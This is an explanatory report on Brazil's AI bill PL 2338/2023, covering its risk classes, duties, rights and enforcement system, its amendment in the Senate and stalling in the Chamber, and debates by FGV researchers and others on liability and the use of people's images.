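# The FGV Center for Technology and Society on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

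## The bill's rules and the research centre that studies them

PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill) would create a general Brazilian law on artificial intelligence. It would ban some uses of AI, set duties for other uses according to their risk, and give rights to people affected by AI systems. A network of regulators, led by the country's data protection authority, would enforce it. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

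The Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) is a research centre at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas. In 2009 it joined the Ministry of Justice in starting the online public consultation that led to the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and companies. Luca Belli, a law professor, heads the centre. Filipe Medon, a researcher there who works on civil liability, sat on the commission that drafted the AI bill. Both usually publish under their own names, so their arguments are not necessarily the centre's position.

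### Where the bill came from

Congress already had an AI bill when the drafting of PL 2338/2023 began. PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was a short text of foundations, principles and guidelines that imposed few concrete duties. The Chamber passed it in 2021, but the Senate chose to start on a fuller bill. According to Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later reported on the new bill, the Senate's president created the Commission of Jurists by an act in 2022. It had 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes led it, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. Their analysis is detailed, but both belong to Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that contributed to the commission's draft and campaigned for the bill.

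They report that much of the private sector wanted a law of principles without risk rules, but the commission included risk rules in its draft. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco (2023) introduced the draft in the Senate in May 2023 as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. A temporary committee, the CTIA, then rewrote it with Gomes as rapporteur.

The article numbers of the Senate text come from the full substitute that Gomes put forward in *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December 2024. Two days later the committee approved it with a few late changes, including the removal of one duty on developers of generative AI and the addition of Article 77 on online content. The core stayed the same, and *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, reproduces Article 13, on prohibited uses, almost exactly as Gomes proposed it. The coalition, which brings together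 more than 50 civil-society organisations, wants stricter rules and prints its preferred wording alongside.

### What counts as AI, and what stays outside

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data or information it receives, how to generate results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These results must be able to influence a virtual or physical environment. The system may have more or less autonomy, and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. Because the definition depends on inference rather than a particular technique, it covers a simple statistical model that ranks job applicants as well as a large chatbot.

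The bill distinguishes three roles. A developer builds a system, or has someone build it, to sell or use under its own name. A distributor makes the system available for others to use. The *aplicador*, or deployer, uses it in its own name or for its own benefit. The bill calls all three "AI agents", meaning companies, public bodies and people, not software.

Article 1 leaves four things outside the law:

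- private use by an individual for non-economic ends;
- systems that serve national defence and nothing else;
- research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, although tests in real conditions must follow the law;
- services that only store or transport data.

Slides that the Câmara dos Deputados prepared for its own committee add the moderation of online content to these exclusions. That is a fair summary of Article 77, but the article works differently from the other exclusions. It leaves to separate legislation any regulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend that content.

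### Two risk classes, not four

The substitute text of the bill has two risk classes, excessive and high, each with its own section in Chapter III. Systems outside both classes are covered by the general duties and rights that apply to all AI, and these are the systems Zanatta and Rielli call "low" risk. Press accounts have described four levels, which Tersandro Vilela lists as excessive, high, medium and low. The bill also uses the label "systemic risk", which applies only to general-purpose and generative systems, regardless of their risk class.

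Under Article 12, a developer, distributor or deployer *may* make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk before putting it on the market or into use. Pacheco's original bill made this step compulsory for every system. In the Senate text it is good practice, which can count in the company's favour when a regulator sets a penalty and can earn it priority in conformity checks. Article 29 still requires the assessment for general-purpose and generative systems, as DataGuidance, a legal information service, also notes.

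A company cannot leave the high-risk class by skipping the assessment, because the duties depend on how the system is used. Regulators can also demand an assessment or reclassify a system after hearing the company. But if the company skipped the assessment, they have no advance record of why it thought its system harmless. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the assessment made compulsory again and argues that this would burden innovation little, since research before launch is already exempt. That seems right for laboratories, but less clearly so for the many firms that buy a finished tool and would have to assess it before use.

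Article 13 sets out the excessive-risk uses, which nobody may develop, implement or use. It covers systems whose purpose is:

- to induce people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or other fundamental rights;
- to exploit vulnerabilities to the same end;
- to judge from personality or past behaviour whether someone will commit a crime;
- to make possible the production or spread of child sexual abuse material.

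The bill also bans autonomous weapons, "universal" social scoring by public authorities when it is illegitimate or disproportionate, and remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in places open to the public.

Several of these bans are narrower than they look. The law does not apply to national defence, so on a plain reading the weapons ban would not cover a system that only the armed forces develop and use. The words "with the purpose of" make the first group of bans depend on intention so, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects, a tool that can generate abuse material escapes the ban if its maker built it for something else. A paragraph of the same article partly addresses this by requiring developers to take measures to curb prohibited uses of their systems, but it does not ban the tool itself.

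The bill bans live biometric identification, with four exceptions. Police may use it in criminal investigations with a judge's prior authorisation; to find victims, missing persons or people in grave danger; to catch offenders in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison; and to recapture fugitives and carry out court orders. The coalition argues that these exceptions legalise most of what Brazilian police forces already do, and that they leave the permitted uses in a "limbo", with no risk class and no governance rules. The first point is serious, but the second is overstated, because Article 13 itself requires proportionality, judicial control and review of matches by a public official, and Article 23 requires an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification.

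High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. Article 14 lists twelve:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure such as water, power and traffic control;
- decisions on admitting, grading or monitoring students;
- hiring, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers;
- access to essential public and private services;
- the ranking of emergency calls;
- help to judges in establishing facts and applying the law;
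- autonomous vehicles in public spaces;
- medical diagnosis and procedures;
- the search of large datasets by police for behavioural patterns;
- the weighing of evidence and prediction of offences by administrative authorities;
- emotion recognition;
- border control.

Many entries carry a qualifier. Medical tools, for instance, count as high-risk only where they pose a relevant risk to physical or mental integrity. The list excludes systems that do not influence the outcome or that perform a narrow procedural task. One entry overlaps with Article 13. It allows administrative authorities to predict offences by profiling individuals, as a high-risk use, while Article 13 bans assessing a person's traits for the risk of crime. The coalition would resolve the overlap by moving the entry to the banned list.

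Article 15 lets the regulators add uses to the high-risk list based on at least one criterion, such as how reversible the harm is, whether the system significantly affects a vulnerable group, or how hard it is to explain and audit. Article 16 gives sector regulators the leading role. Each decides which applications of the twelve purposes count as high risk in its own market, after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. A company that disagrees with its classification can petition the regulator.

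### Duties

Every developer, distributor and deployer must keep its systems safe and respect the rights of the people affected (Article 17). Article 18 adds duties for high-risk systems and divides them by role. Deployers must document the system, its tests and the degree of human supervision, check its results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination, and act against bias that arises from their own use. Developers must keep records that let deployers meet these duties, log the system's operation, test its safety and supply enough information for others to interpret its results. The standard is "reasonable efforts" in light of the state of the art. A deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on the developer's duties.

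The heaviest obligation is the algorithmic impact assessment in Articles 25 to 28. Before launch, the developer or deployer of a high-risk system must analyse its effects on fundamental rights, the measures that would reduce harm and how well those measures work. It must repeat the assessment throughout the system's life and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. If an unexpected risk to people's rights emerges later, it must tell the sector regulator immediately. Article 23 also requires public bodies to log who used a high-risk system and for what purpose, publish their preliminary assessments, and stop using a system if the impact assessment finds risks that they cannot remove or substantially reduce.

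Article 29 requires documentation and the preliminary assessment for general-purpose systems, which can perform many different tasks, and for generative systems, which produce text, images, audio, video or code. Article 30 applies only if that assessment finds systemic risk, meaning potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. The developer must then document its tests and the risks it could not mitigate, use only lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data, work to reduce energy use and write clear instructions for the firms that build on the model. These duties still apply if the model is released under a free, open-source licence. A separate rule on labelling synthetic content applies regardless of risk class.

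### Rights

Article 5 gives three rights to people affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk. They have the right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, unless it serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. They also keep their privacy and data protection rights, including those under the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law. Finally, they have the right to be free from unlawful or abusive discrimination and to have discriminatory bias corrected.

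Article 6 reserves three more for people affected by high-risk systems:

- an explanation of the decision, recommendation or prediction;
- the ability to contest it and request a review;
- human review of decisions, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the art.

The explanation must be free and in plain language, but it need not reveal trade secrets, and regulation has yet to set the deadline for providing it. Pacheco's original bill applied the right to an explanation to every system and set a deadline of fifteen days, renewable once. Article 8 separately requires human *supervision* of high-risk systems, unless a company proves it impossible or it would take disproportionate effort, in which case the company must find an effective alternative. People can enforce all these rights before the regulators or in court, individually or collectively. The existing consumer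 and civil codes govern liability for damage.

### The SIA and the penalties

Article 45 creates the SIA, the national system for AI regulation and governance. The ANPD, the data protection authority, coordinates the system, but sector regulators keep their own powers and do not answer to the ANPD. Zanatta and Rielli name the telecoms, health, aviation and electricity agencies and the Central Bank among these regulators.

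The ANPD issues general rules. With the other members of the SIA, it also writes binding rules on what companies must disclose, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. It can order audits of high-risk systems, and it publishes the consolidated list of those systems. Where an economic activity has no regulator of its own, the ANPD has full power to regulate, inspect and punish (Article 47). Elsewhere, the sector regulator sets the specific rules, carries out inspections and imposes penalties (Article 48).

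The system also includes two advisory bodies. The CRIA, a permanent regulatory cooperation council coordinated by the ANPD, brings regulators and civil society together to produce guidelines, studies and public debate. It cannot punish anyone. The CECIA is a committee of scientists and experts. A later presidential proposal, reproduced by the IAB (2026), a lawyers' institute, would add a body that includes the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries.

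Penalties under Article 50 begin with a warning. Fines can reach R$50 million per infraction or 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil. The wording of 3 December leaves unclear whether the percentage is an alternative ceiling or is itself capped at R$50 million, as it is in the LGPD. Regulators can also publicise the infraction, bar a company from supervised test schemes for up to five years, forbid it to process certain databases, and permanently suspend a system. A company that develops, supplies or uses a prohibited system faces at least a fine and a partial or total suspension of its activities. Public bodies face most of the same sanctions but not fines.

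### A bank that scores loan applicants

A bank might use a model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to repay, based on their income, debts and payment history, and refuse those who score too low. The model is an AI system under the bill because it infers a prediction that shapes a decision, and no exclusion applies. The bill's bans do not apply either, because the ban on social scoring binds only public authorities and the ban on predicting behaviour concerns crime.

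It is much harder to settle whether the model is high risk. Pacheco's 2023 bill listed credit scoring, but Article 14 does not, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede asks deputies to restore it because of evidence that such systems discriminate unfairly. Under Article 14, the model could qualify only through the entry on access to "essential" private services, if a loan counts as one. But the 2023 bill had both that entry and a separate one for credit, which suggests that its drafters did not think the first covered the second. The Central Bank, as sector regulator, could still list credit scoring under Article 16, or the SIA could add it under Article 15. Until one of them did so, the bank could reasonably treat its model as not high risk.

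If the model is classified as high risk, the bank must test its results for discrimination, document human supervision, complete an impact assessment before launch and publish the conclusions. If the bank built the model, it also has the developer's duties. A rejected applicant can ask why, contest the score and have a person review the refusal, though the bank may withhold information it can defend as a trade secret.

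If the model is not high risk, the bill gives the applicant the right to know that a machine was involved and the right not to suffer discrimination, but it does not give a right to an explanation or human review. Article 20 of the LGPD fills part of this gap. It already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, including credit profiles, and ask for the criteria behind them. However, it does not guarantee that a human will do the review, and it may not apply where a bank employee formally signs off on the score.

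In either case the Central Bank would supervise the bank's use of AI and impose any penalty under the new law, while the ANPD would keep its powers over the personal data in the model. A lender that no sector regulator covers would answer to the ANPD for both.

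## How the bill changed in the Senate and stalled in the Chamber

The text the Senate passed in December 2024 differs on several points, including credit scoring, from the bill Pacheco introduced nineteen months earlier. Some of the changes weakened the bill and others made it stricter. Participants have said who asked for a few of them. For the rest, critics have mostly inferred who asked based on who stood to gain.

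### From the jurists' draft to the committee's text

The Senate set up the CTIA in August 2023, at Pacheco's request, with 13 full members under Senator Carlos Viana. All the Senate's AI bills then went to it together. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for a meeting on 18 June 2024, lists nine besides PL 2338/2023, some of them very different from it. PL 5051/2019 would have limited AI systems to assisting human decisions and made whoever supervised them liable. PL 210/2024 would have let anyone refuse to deal with an AI system and ask for a person instead.

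Gomes circulated a first substitute text in April 2024, then a formal report in June and a supplement in July. The June report recommended approving PL 2338/2023 in rewritten form and setting the other nine bills aside. Senators kept filing amendments, and 49 were waiting for Gomes's opinion on the day of the meeting. The bill also grew from 45 articles in Pacheco's version to at least 77 in the Senate's final text.

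| Subject | Pacheco's bill, May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every system | Voluntary, except for general-purpose and generative systems |
| Right to an explanation | Covers every system | Covers high-risk systems only |
| Credit scoring | High risk | Not on the high-risk list |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | High risk | Prohibited, despite an overlapping high-risk entry for administrative authorities |
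| Live biometric identification by police | Needs a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation | The bill itself permits it in four situations |
| Enforcement | One authority, which the government would choose | Sector regulators under ANPD coordination |
| Copyright | An exception for data mining by research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries | Developers must disclose the works they use, respect refusals and pay |

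As the table shows, the bill became stricter on crime prediction. Pacheco's version would have allowed the authorities to score how likely a person was to offend, subject to extra duties. André Fernandes, a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, that this use of AI was a disaster, and cited Compas, a US risk-scoring tool. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge used its score when sentencing Eric Loomis, a Black man who had fled from the police, to six years in prison.

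Zanatta and Rielli trace two of the changes to particular groups. Businesses in several industries wanted the existing regulators to enforce the law, because they feared a concentration of power in a new state agency. By mid-2024 Gomes had dropped the single authority in favour of the SIA.

The copyright section followed an artists' campaign that the singer Marisa Monte helped start. Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and the actor Fernanda Torres were among those who signed a letter to the senators. Under the new rules, a developer must publish a summary of the protected works it used. Rights holders can forbid uses that conflict with their interests and negotiate payment collectively. The payment must take into account the developer's size, and only holders who live in Brazil can claim it. Non-commercial use by research institutions, libraries, museums and schools stays free if they obtained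 the works lawfully.

Zanatta and Rielli offer no such explanation for the deletion of credit scoring. Gomes named Febraban, the banks' federation, among the supporters when he presented the final report. This shows that the banks accepted the text as a whole, but not that they asked for the deletion.

### The cuts of November 2024

The committee was due to vote in July 2024, but Viana postponed the vote. On 28 November Gomes read out a new text, which removed most of the worker protections in earlier drafts. Those drafts included measures to limit mass layoffs, gave workers a part in algorithmic impact assessments and guaranteed human review of automated decisions about them. Under Article 58, the regulators must instead work with the Ministry of Labour on guidelines to reduce harm to workers, improve safety, support collective bargaining and promote training.

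According to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes made the cut at the request of the CNI, the national confederation of industry. This is the best-supported case of industry changing the text, although the evidence is the word of people who opposed the change. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers who belong to the media-rights group Diracom, also write in an opinion piece for Brasil de Fato that the CNI wanted the worker protections removed. They blame the committee's earlier failure to vote on lobbying by the CNI and technology firms, along with resistance from the right. Viana's decision to postpone the vote is documented, but this explanation for the delay is their interpretation.

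Removing the human review provision hurt workers less than the critics suggest. Employment decisions are still on the high-risk list, so workers keep the right to human review in Article 6. But nothing in the bill replaces the limits on mass layoffs or the right to take part in impact assessments.

The November text also let more kinds of projects qualify for simplified duties. Valente and Martins point to two new grounds. The first is encouraging innovation that builds the country's technological autonomy, and the second covers "projects of public interest" and those that serve industrial or science policy. The wording is broad enough to cover much of what Brazilian firms might want to build. A simplified regime still contains some duties, so the damage depends on how many the regulators drop.

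Some participants in the negotiations made a third proposal, to close the high-risk list so that only Congress could add new uses. It failed, and Gomes kept the regulators' power to add them. Valente and Martins argued that a closed list would make the law out of date from the start. They say the federal government, which had quietly supported the bill, began to back the weaker version once its economic and industry ministries joined the talks, "possibly" under the influence of business. Zanatta and Rielli also describe pressure to relax Article 15, "possibly supported by the federal government".

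### The last week in the Senate

Gomes made further changes, mainly concerning online content and generative AI, before the CTIA unanimously approved the bill on 5 December. The November version of Article 15 had allowed regulators to classify a use as high risk because it threatened information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Gomes said he deleted that criterion to protect free expression. Article 77, which leaves content moderation and recommendation to separate legislation, dates from the same week.

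The changes made in the last week clearly removed the easiest way for regulators to add social media's recommendation systems to the high-risk list later. Regulators could still try to use another criterion, such as the effect on vulnerable groups, but a platform would have a strong defence in Article 77. The texts do not establish that recommendation systems were removed from the list itself. They were not on Pacheco's 2023 list and are not among the twelve uses in the December text. Zanatta and Rielli, who compared the November and December versions, report no deletion of such an entry from Article 14, although one of the earlier 2024 drafts may have contained it.

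It is less clear who asked for this than in the case of the worker rules. Valente and Martins had reported that digital platforms and supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro were attacking the provisions on social networks. The result matches what those opponents wanted, and Gomes's stated reason matches their public argument, but neither is evidence of a specific request.

The deleted duty would have required all developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information before putting a system on the market. In the final text, the comparable duties in Article 30 apply only where there is systemic risk, so they cover only a few developers. Developers themselves make the first judgement about whether they are covered, through the preliminary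 assessment.

The clearest written requests from this period came from Senator Marcos Rogério, a member of Gomes's party, who proposed amendments to delete the copyright section and the remaining protections for workers. Gomes rejected both, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December.

### Was the bill too detailed?

Industry argued that rules on digital technology hold back innovation and the businesses that depend on it. Rogério applied this argument to particular articles in his amendments. He wrote that the worker provisions "create excessive bureaucracy and regulations that could hinder adoption" and that copyright was too complex to settle without more detailed analysis. Brasil de Fato reported that the CNI, Google and Meta were also resisting the bill in the days before the committee vote.

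Critics replied that detailed duties do little if few systems have to meet them. Fernandes called the remaining controls "partially sufficient". He thought too much had moved out of the high-risk class and too many rules had become "good practices", which he considered useful but not strong enough given the harm AI had already done. The preliminary assessment is a clear example of a rule that became a good practice.

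The cost argument is most convincing against duties that applied to everyone before anyone knew whether a system was dangerous, like the compulsory assessment. It is weaker against workers' right to take part in impact assessments. An employer that uses AI to hire or dismiss people must carry out an impact assessment anyway, so the deleted rule would have added only consultation. The limits on mass layoffs would have cost employers money however simply Congress had drafted them, because they restricted dismissals. Criticising the bill as too detailed therefore does not settle the dispute over those limits, which is about labour policy.

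Both sides accepted the result, at least for now. Gomes cited the support of Febraban, the health-sector confederation CNSaúde, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. FIESP had sided with the CNI against the unions over the worker rules. Zanatta and Rielli complained about the cuts but welcomed the final text "very positively" and urged the Chamber to pass it without further losses. This looks like a bargain that narrowed the bill's duties in exchange for wider support. It explains why the coalition could endorse the bill in the Senate and then ask deputies to restore parts of it.

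### The Chamber's committee and the government's second bill

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held public hearings in 2025. No CTS-FGV researcher appears to have testified at these hearings or commented publicly on the cuts of late 2024, though Medon spoke to another Chamber committee in December 2024.

In the same year the government sent Congress PL 6237/2025, a separate bill on AI governance, probably for constitutional reasons. Only the president may propose laws that create bodies in the federal administration, and Brazilian courts have struck down laws that legislators proposed to give such bodies new duties. A senator proposed PL 2338/2023, which creates the SIA and puts the ANPD in charge of it, so a company facing a fine could argue that the regulator's powers were invalid from the start. A bill from the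 president avoids that objection, but the rules and a secure legal basis for enforcing them now depend on two bills that Congress has to keep consistent.

### Delay until after the election

In early June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted the special committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). But on 9 June he postponed the vote. The Chamber was still drafting its text, and progress depended on talks with the Senate, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The unfinished document was Ribeiro's report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*.

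Motta's condition makes sense under Brazilian procedure. If the Chamber amends a bill that began in the Senate, the bill goes back to the senators, who can accept the amendments or reject them and keep their own version. Without an agreement, deputies could approve changes that the Senate would undo. The condition also gives opponents of the bill an easy way to delay it, because either house can hold up an agreement.

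By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described a regulatory vacuum for companies, even as they had to meet strict, immediate demands from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign. On 3 August Congress's advisory council on the media discussed whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for their material, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). The Senate's copyright compromise was evidently still open to challenge. By 1 October the bill had 37 others attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

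After President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was re-elected, reports differed on how soon the government would push for a vote. JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026), published on 3 November, expected AI regulation to return to the agenda in Lula's next term, when the balance of power in Congress would be different. On 19 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) called AI regulation a priority for the end of 2026. Six days later, Alves (2026), in *Desenrola, big techs e bets*, listed the government's main aims as a debt-relief programme, regulation of big technology firms, an end to online betting and the 2027 budget.

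The "big tech" item was a different bill, PL 4675/2025, on competition in digital markets. The Chamber passed it on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The bill would create a unit in Cade, the competition authority, to investigate large platforms and prepare decisions on special obligations for them. Since deputies passed this contested technology bill in the same crowded weeks, lack of time cannot fully explain the delay to the AI bill.

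Some critics blame the rapporteur. Lourenço (2026) reports in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that Ribeiro favours looser AI rules and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. Ribeiro was also rapporteur for a bill giving data centres tax breaks, which the government first expected to cost R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accuses the deputy of hollowing out AI regulation and suspects industry interests are the reason.

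The trip and the tax bill are on the public record, but they do not show why Ribeiro holds these views. Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that in June Ribeiro asked for the data-centre bill to have priority but ruled out adding its incentives to the AI bill. That decision complicates the accusation, because it kept a costly benefit for the industry out of a law meant to regulate it. Ribeiro's substitute text will be a better test of the accusation, but by 5 December 2026 there was no sign of a finished one.

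Grandi (2026) reports in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* that Motta has announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget. If the Chamber does not vote on the AI bill in those weeks, the bill will remain pending when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve Senate bills at the end of a term. But the special committee will dissolve, and the new Chamber will have to decide who takes over its work.

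## Rights, liability and the use of people's images

The text awaiting the new Chamber is almost the same as the one Filipe Medon discussed with a Chamber committee on 4 December 2024, the day before the CTIA approved it. In that talk, *O conceito de inteligência artificial e o direito à imagem*, he urged Congress to pass the bill, backed its approach to liability and proposed new articles on the use of people's faces and voices.

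### Rights and the cost of duties

Medon wants Brazil to keep a single law for all sectors, combining risk rules with individual rights. These rights let people challenge a result themselves instead of waiting for a regulator to act. Medon calls this combination a *jabuticaba*, after a fruit native to Brazil. Brazilians often use the word to mock something that exists only in their country, but he means it as praise.

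He would extend these rights further, especially the right to a review of automated decisions, which he describes as an existing gap in the LGPD. Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) point out in *AI Regulation in Brazil* that Article 20 of that law applies to any automated decision that affects a person's interests, which can make it more forceful than the European equivalent. However, the article does not guarantee a human reviewer.

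The bill that Senado Federal published in May 2023 would have closed most of the gap. It let people ask for human review of any AI decision that significantly affected them, whatever the system's risk class. They could also contest results that came from statistically unreliable methods or ignored their individual characteristics. A human had to make the final decision if it was hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life. The later Senate text limits human review to high-risk systems, so it covers a rejected job applicant but probably not a rejected loan applicant.

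Medon answers the usual objection that such duties slow innovation by arguing that rights and technological development do not conflict if Congress calibrates the duties well. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls the choice between them a false one. Medon compares regulation to a medicine that sustains life at the right dose and kills in excess.

CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth with funding from more than 85 companies, commented on the 2023 bill in January 2024. It warned that treating everyone in the AI supply chain alike would harm "smaller entities, open-source developers, and innovators". It objected to the bill's approach to liability but supported its provisions on transparency, explanation and redress. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, considers the lack of a specific AI law a source of legal uncertainty. So some business groups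 accept Medon's general point but disagree about how much regulation is needed.

Medon's reply is incomplete here. The bill bases duties mostly on the risk of a use rather than the size of the firm. A five-person startup that sells software for ranking job applicants would need an impact assessment just as a multinational would, but would have far less revenue to pay for it. The 2023 bill let the regulator set different requirements for small firms and startups, and the Senate text allows simplified duties for some projects, but the savings from either would depend on rules that nobody has written. Medon's slides contain no cost estimates. His argument shows that rights and innovation can coexist, but it leaves open whether this bill imposes the right amount of regulation.

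### Two corrections to the definition of AI

Medon praised the Senate draft for adopting the OECD's definition of AI. He argued that a shared definition helps trade and investment because AI products cross borders. CIPL had asked for the same change because the 2023 definition included systems based on "logic and knowledge representation". CIPL thought this could cover almost any software, even a sophisticated Excel sheet with rules written entirely by humans.

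Medon still wanted to correct the draft's reference to systems that can influence a "virtual, physical or real" environment. He saw no difference between "physical" and "real", and objected that the wording implies virtual environments are not real. The OECD had already replaced "real" with "physical" in its definition for this reason.

He also wanted the definition to mention adaptiveness, the ability of some systems to keep changing after release. For example, a recommendation system may adjust to a user's tastes, and a voice recognition system to a user's speech. The definition the Senate approved mentions autonomy but not adaptiveness.

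Neither correction would much change which systems the law covers. The OECD says that systems *vary* in adaptiveness, so a system with none can still count as AI. If Congress adopted Medon's suggestion, it would need to keep that wording, because making adaptiveness a condition would exclude a credit-scoring model that stayed fixed after training.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

In an ordinary fault-based claim, the victim must prove that they suffered harm, that the defendant acted carelessly or deliberately, and that this conduct caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim must still prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm.

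The 2023 bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems strictly liable, each in proportion to their part in the damage. For other systems, the bill presumed fault and the defendant had to disprove it. A company could escape liability by proving that it had not supplied, used or profited from the system, or that the victim, a third party or an unavoidable outside event was solely responsible. Consumer claims stayed under the consumer code, which already imposes strict liability on suppliers.

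The Senate replaced most of this with references to existing law. *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) reproduces the main articles. Article 35 applies the consumer code to consumer claims, and Article 36 applies the Civil Code and special laws to other claims. To choose between fault and strict liability, the judge must consider the system's autonomy and risk, and whether the parties already have their own liability regime. Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage in the case or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Companies remain liable for harm they cause while testing systems under a regulator's supervision.

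Medon supports the change because he thinks Brazilian law already provides satisfactory answers. Long before, at a hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he asked whether Brazil needed to legislate on AI liability at all, while insisting that full compensation for victims should be the goal. At the same hearing, the law professor Anderson Schreiber compared a single rule for AI to a single liability rule for every medical technique. The Commission of Jurists still went on to draft a special regime.

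Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, seems to have moved in the opposite direction. In 2022 she told the hearing she preferred existing rules and expected them to lead to strict liability in most cases. She now calls the Senate's reliance on existing rules a step backwards. In her view, the 2023 regime gave companies a reason to assess and document risks in advance, whereas the Senate text leaves judges to develop standards case by case, perhaps inconsistently. She welcomes Article 37 but says it gives no criteria for deciding when proof is too difficult.

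Her point about documentation is strongest for lower-risk systems, where good records could help a company disprove fault. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so its main reason to assess risks is to prevent accidents.

Belli and colleagues were writing about PL 21/2020, an earlier bill that made fault-based liability the general rule. They argued that victims would have to discover that an AI system was involved, show that it had harmed them unlawfully and trace the harm to someone's conduct. Most people could not do this, so they called the requirement a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for an impossible proof. The final version of PL 21/2020 added strict liability for consumer cases and public services. The three researchers accepted fault-based liability in some situations, but wanted the law to specify several liability regimes based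 on the system's use, risk and autonomy, each company's role and the user's vulnerability.

Idec (2024), a consumer association, went further and asked the Senate for strict and joint liability for every AI system. Joint liability means a victim can claim the full amount from any company in the chain. Idec argued that reversing the burden of proof was not enough, because AI is opaque and it is hard to locate a defect or assign fault among several firms. It also thought fault-based liability would weaken companies' incentive to monitor quality. Like Medon, it said Brazilian law already had adequate answers. But Idec read the Civil Code's rule on risky activities as imposing strict liability for AI in general, while Medon did not specify in the slides which uses that rule covers.

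### One disputed voice under five rules

Medon and Mulholland both cite a São Paulo case in which a professional announcer sued a shopping centre's retailers' association, alleging that an advertising campaign had used his voice without permission. The association showed that it had generated the voice with a Microsoft AI tool, and the first judge dismissed the claim. In October 2024 the state appeal court annulled that decision. It held that using a commercial AI tool does not remove the user's duty of care, and ordered an expert comparison of the voices.

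The announcer was not suing as a customer, so the table leaves consumer law aside.

| Approach | Rule for the claim | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| PL 21/2020 | The announcer must prove fault | He would have to show carelessness without access to the model or its training data |
| 2023 bill | Presumed fault, because advertising is not on the high-risk list | The defendant would have to disprove fault or establish a defence |
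| Senate text | Civil Code, with a reversed burden if proof is too difficult | He would have a good argument for reversal, but the judge would decide whether fault matters |
| Belli and colleagues | A regime suited to the use, risk, autonomy and parties | He should not face an impossible proof, but the paper does not say which regime would apply |
| Idec | Strict and joint liability | He could claim the full amount from the association or the developer without proving fault |

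Strict liability alone, however, does not settle the main factual question, which is whether the voice is his. Article 37 could help him more, because it lets the judge reverse the burden of proof for every element of the claim, including causation. Idec argues that a reversed burden should accompany strict liability, which would give him both advantages. But a reversal could be hard on the association, which bought a finished tool and may not know whose recordings the developer used. Small firms that buy AI tools would face the same problem.

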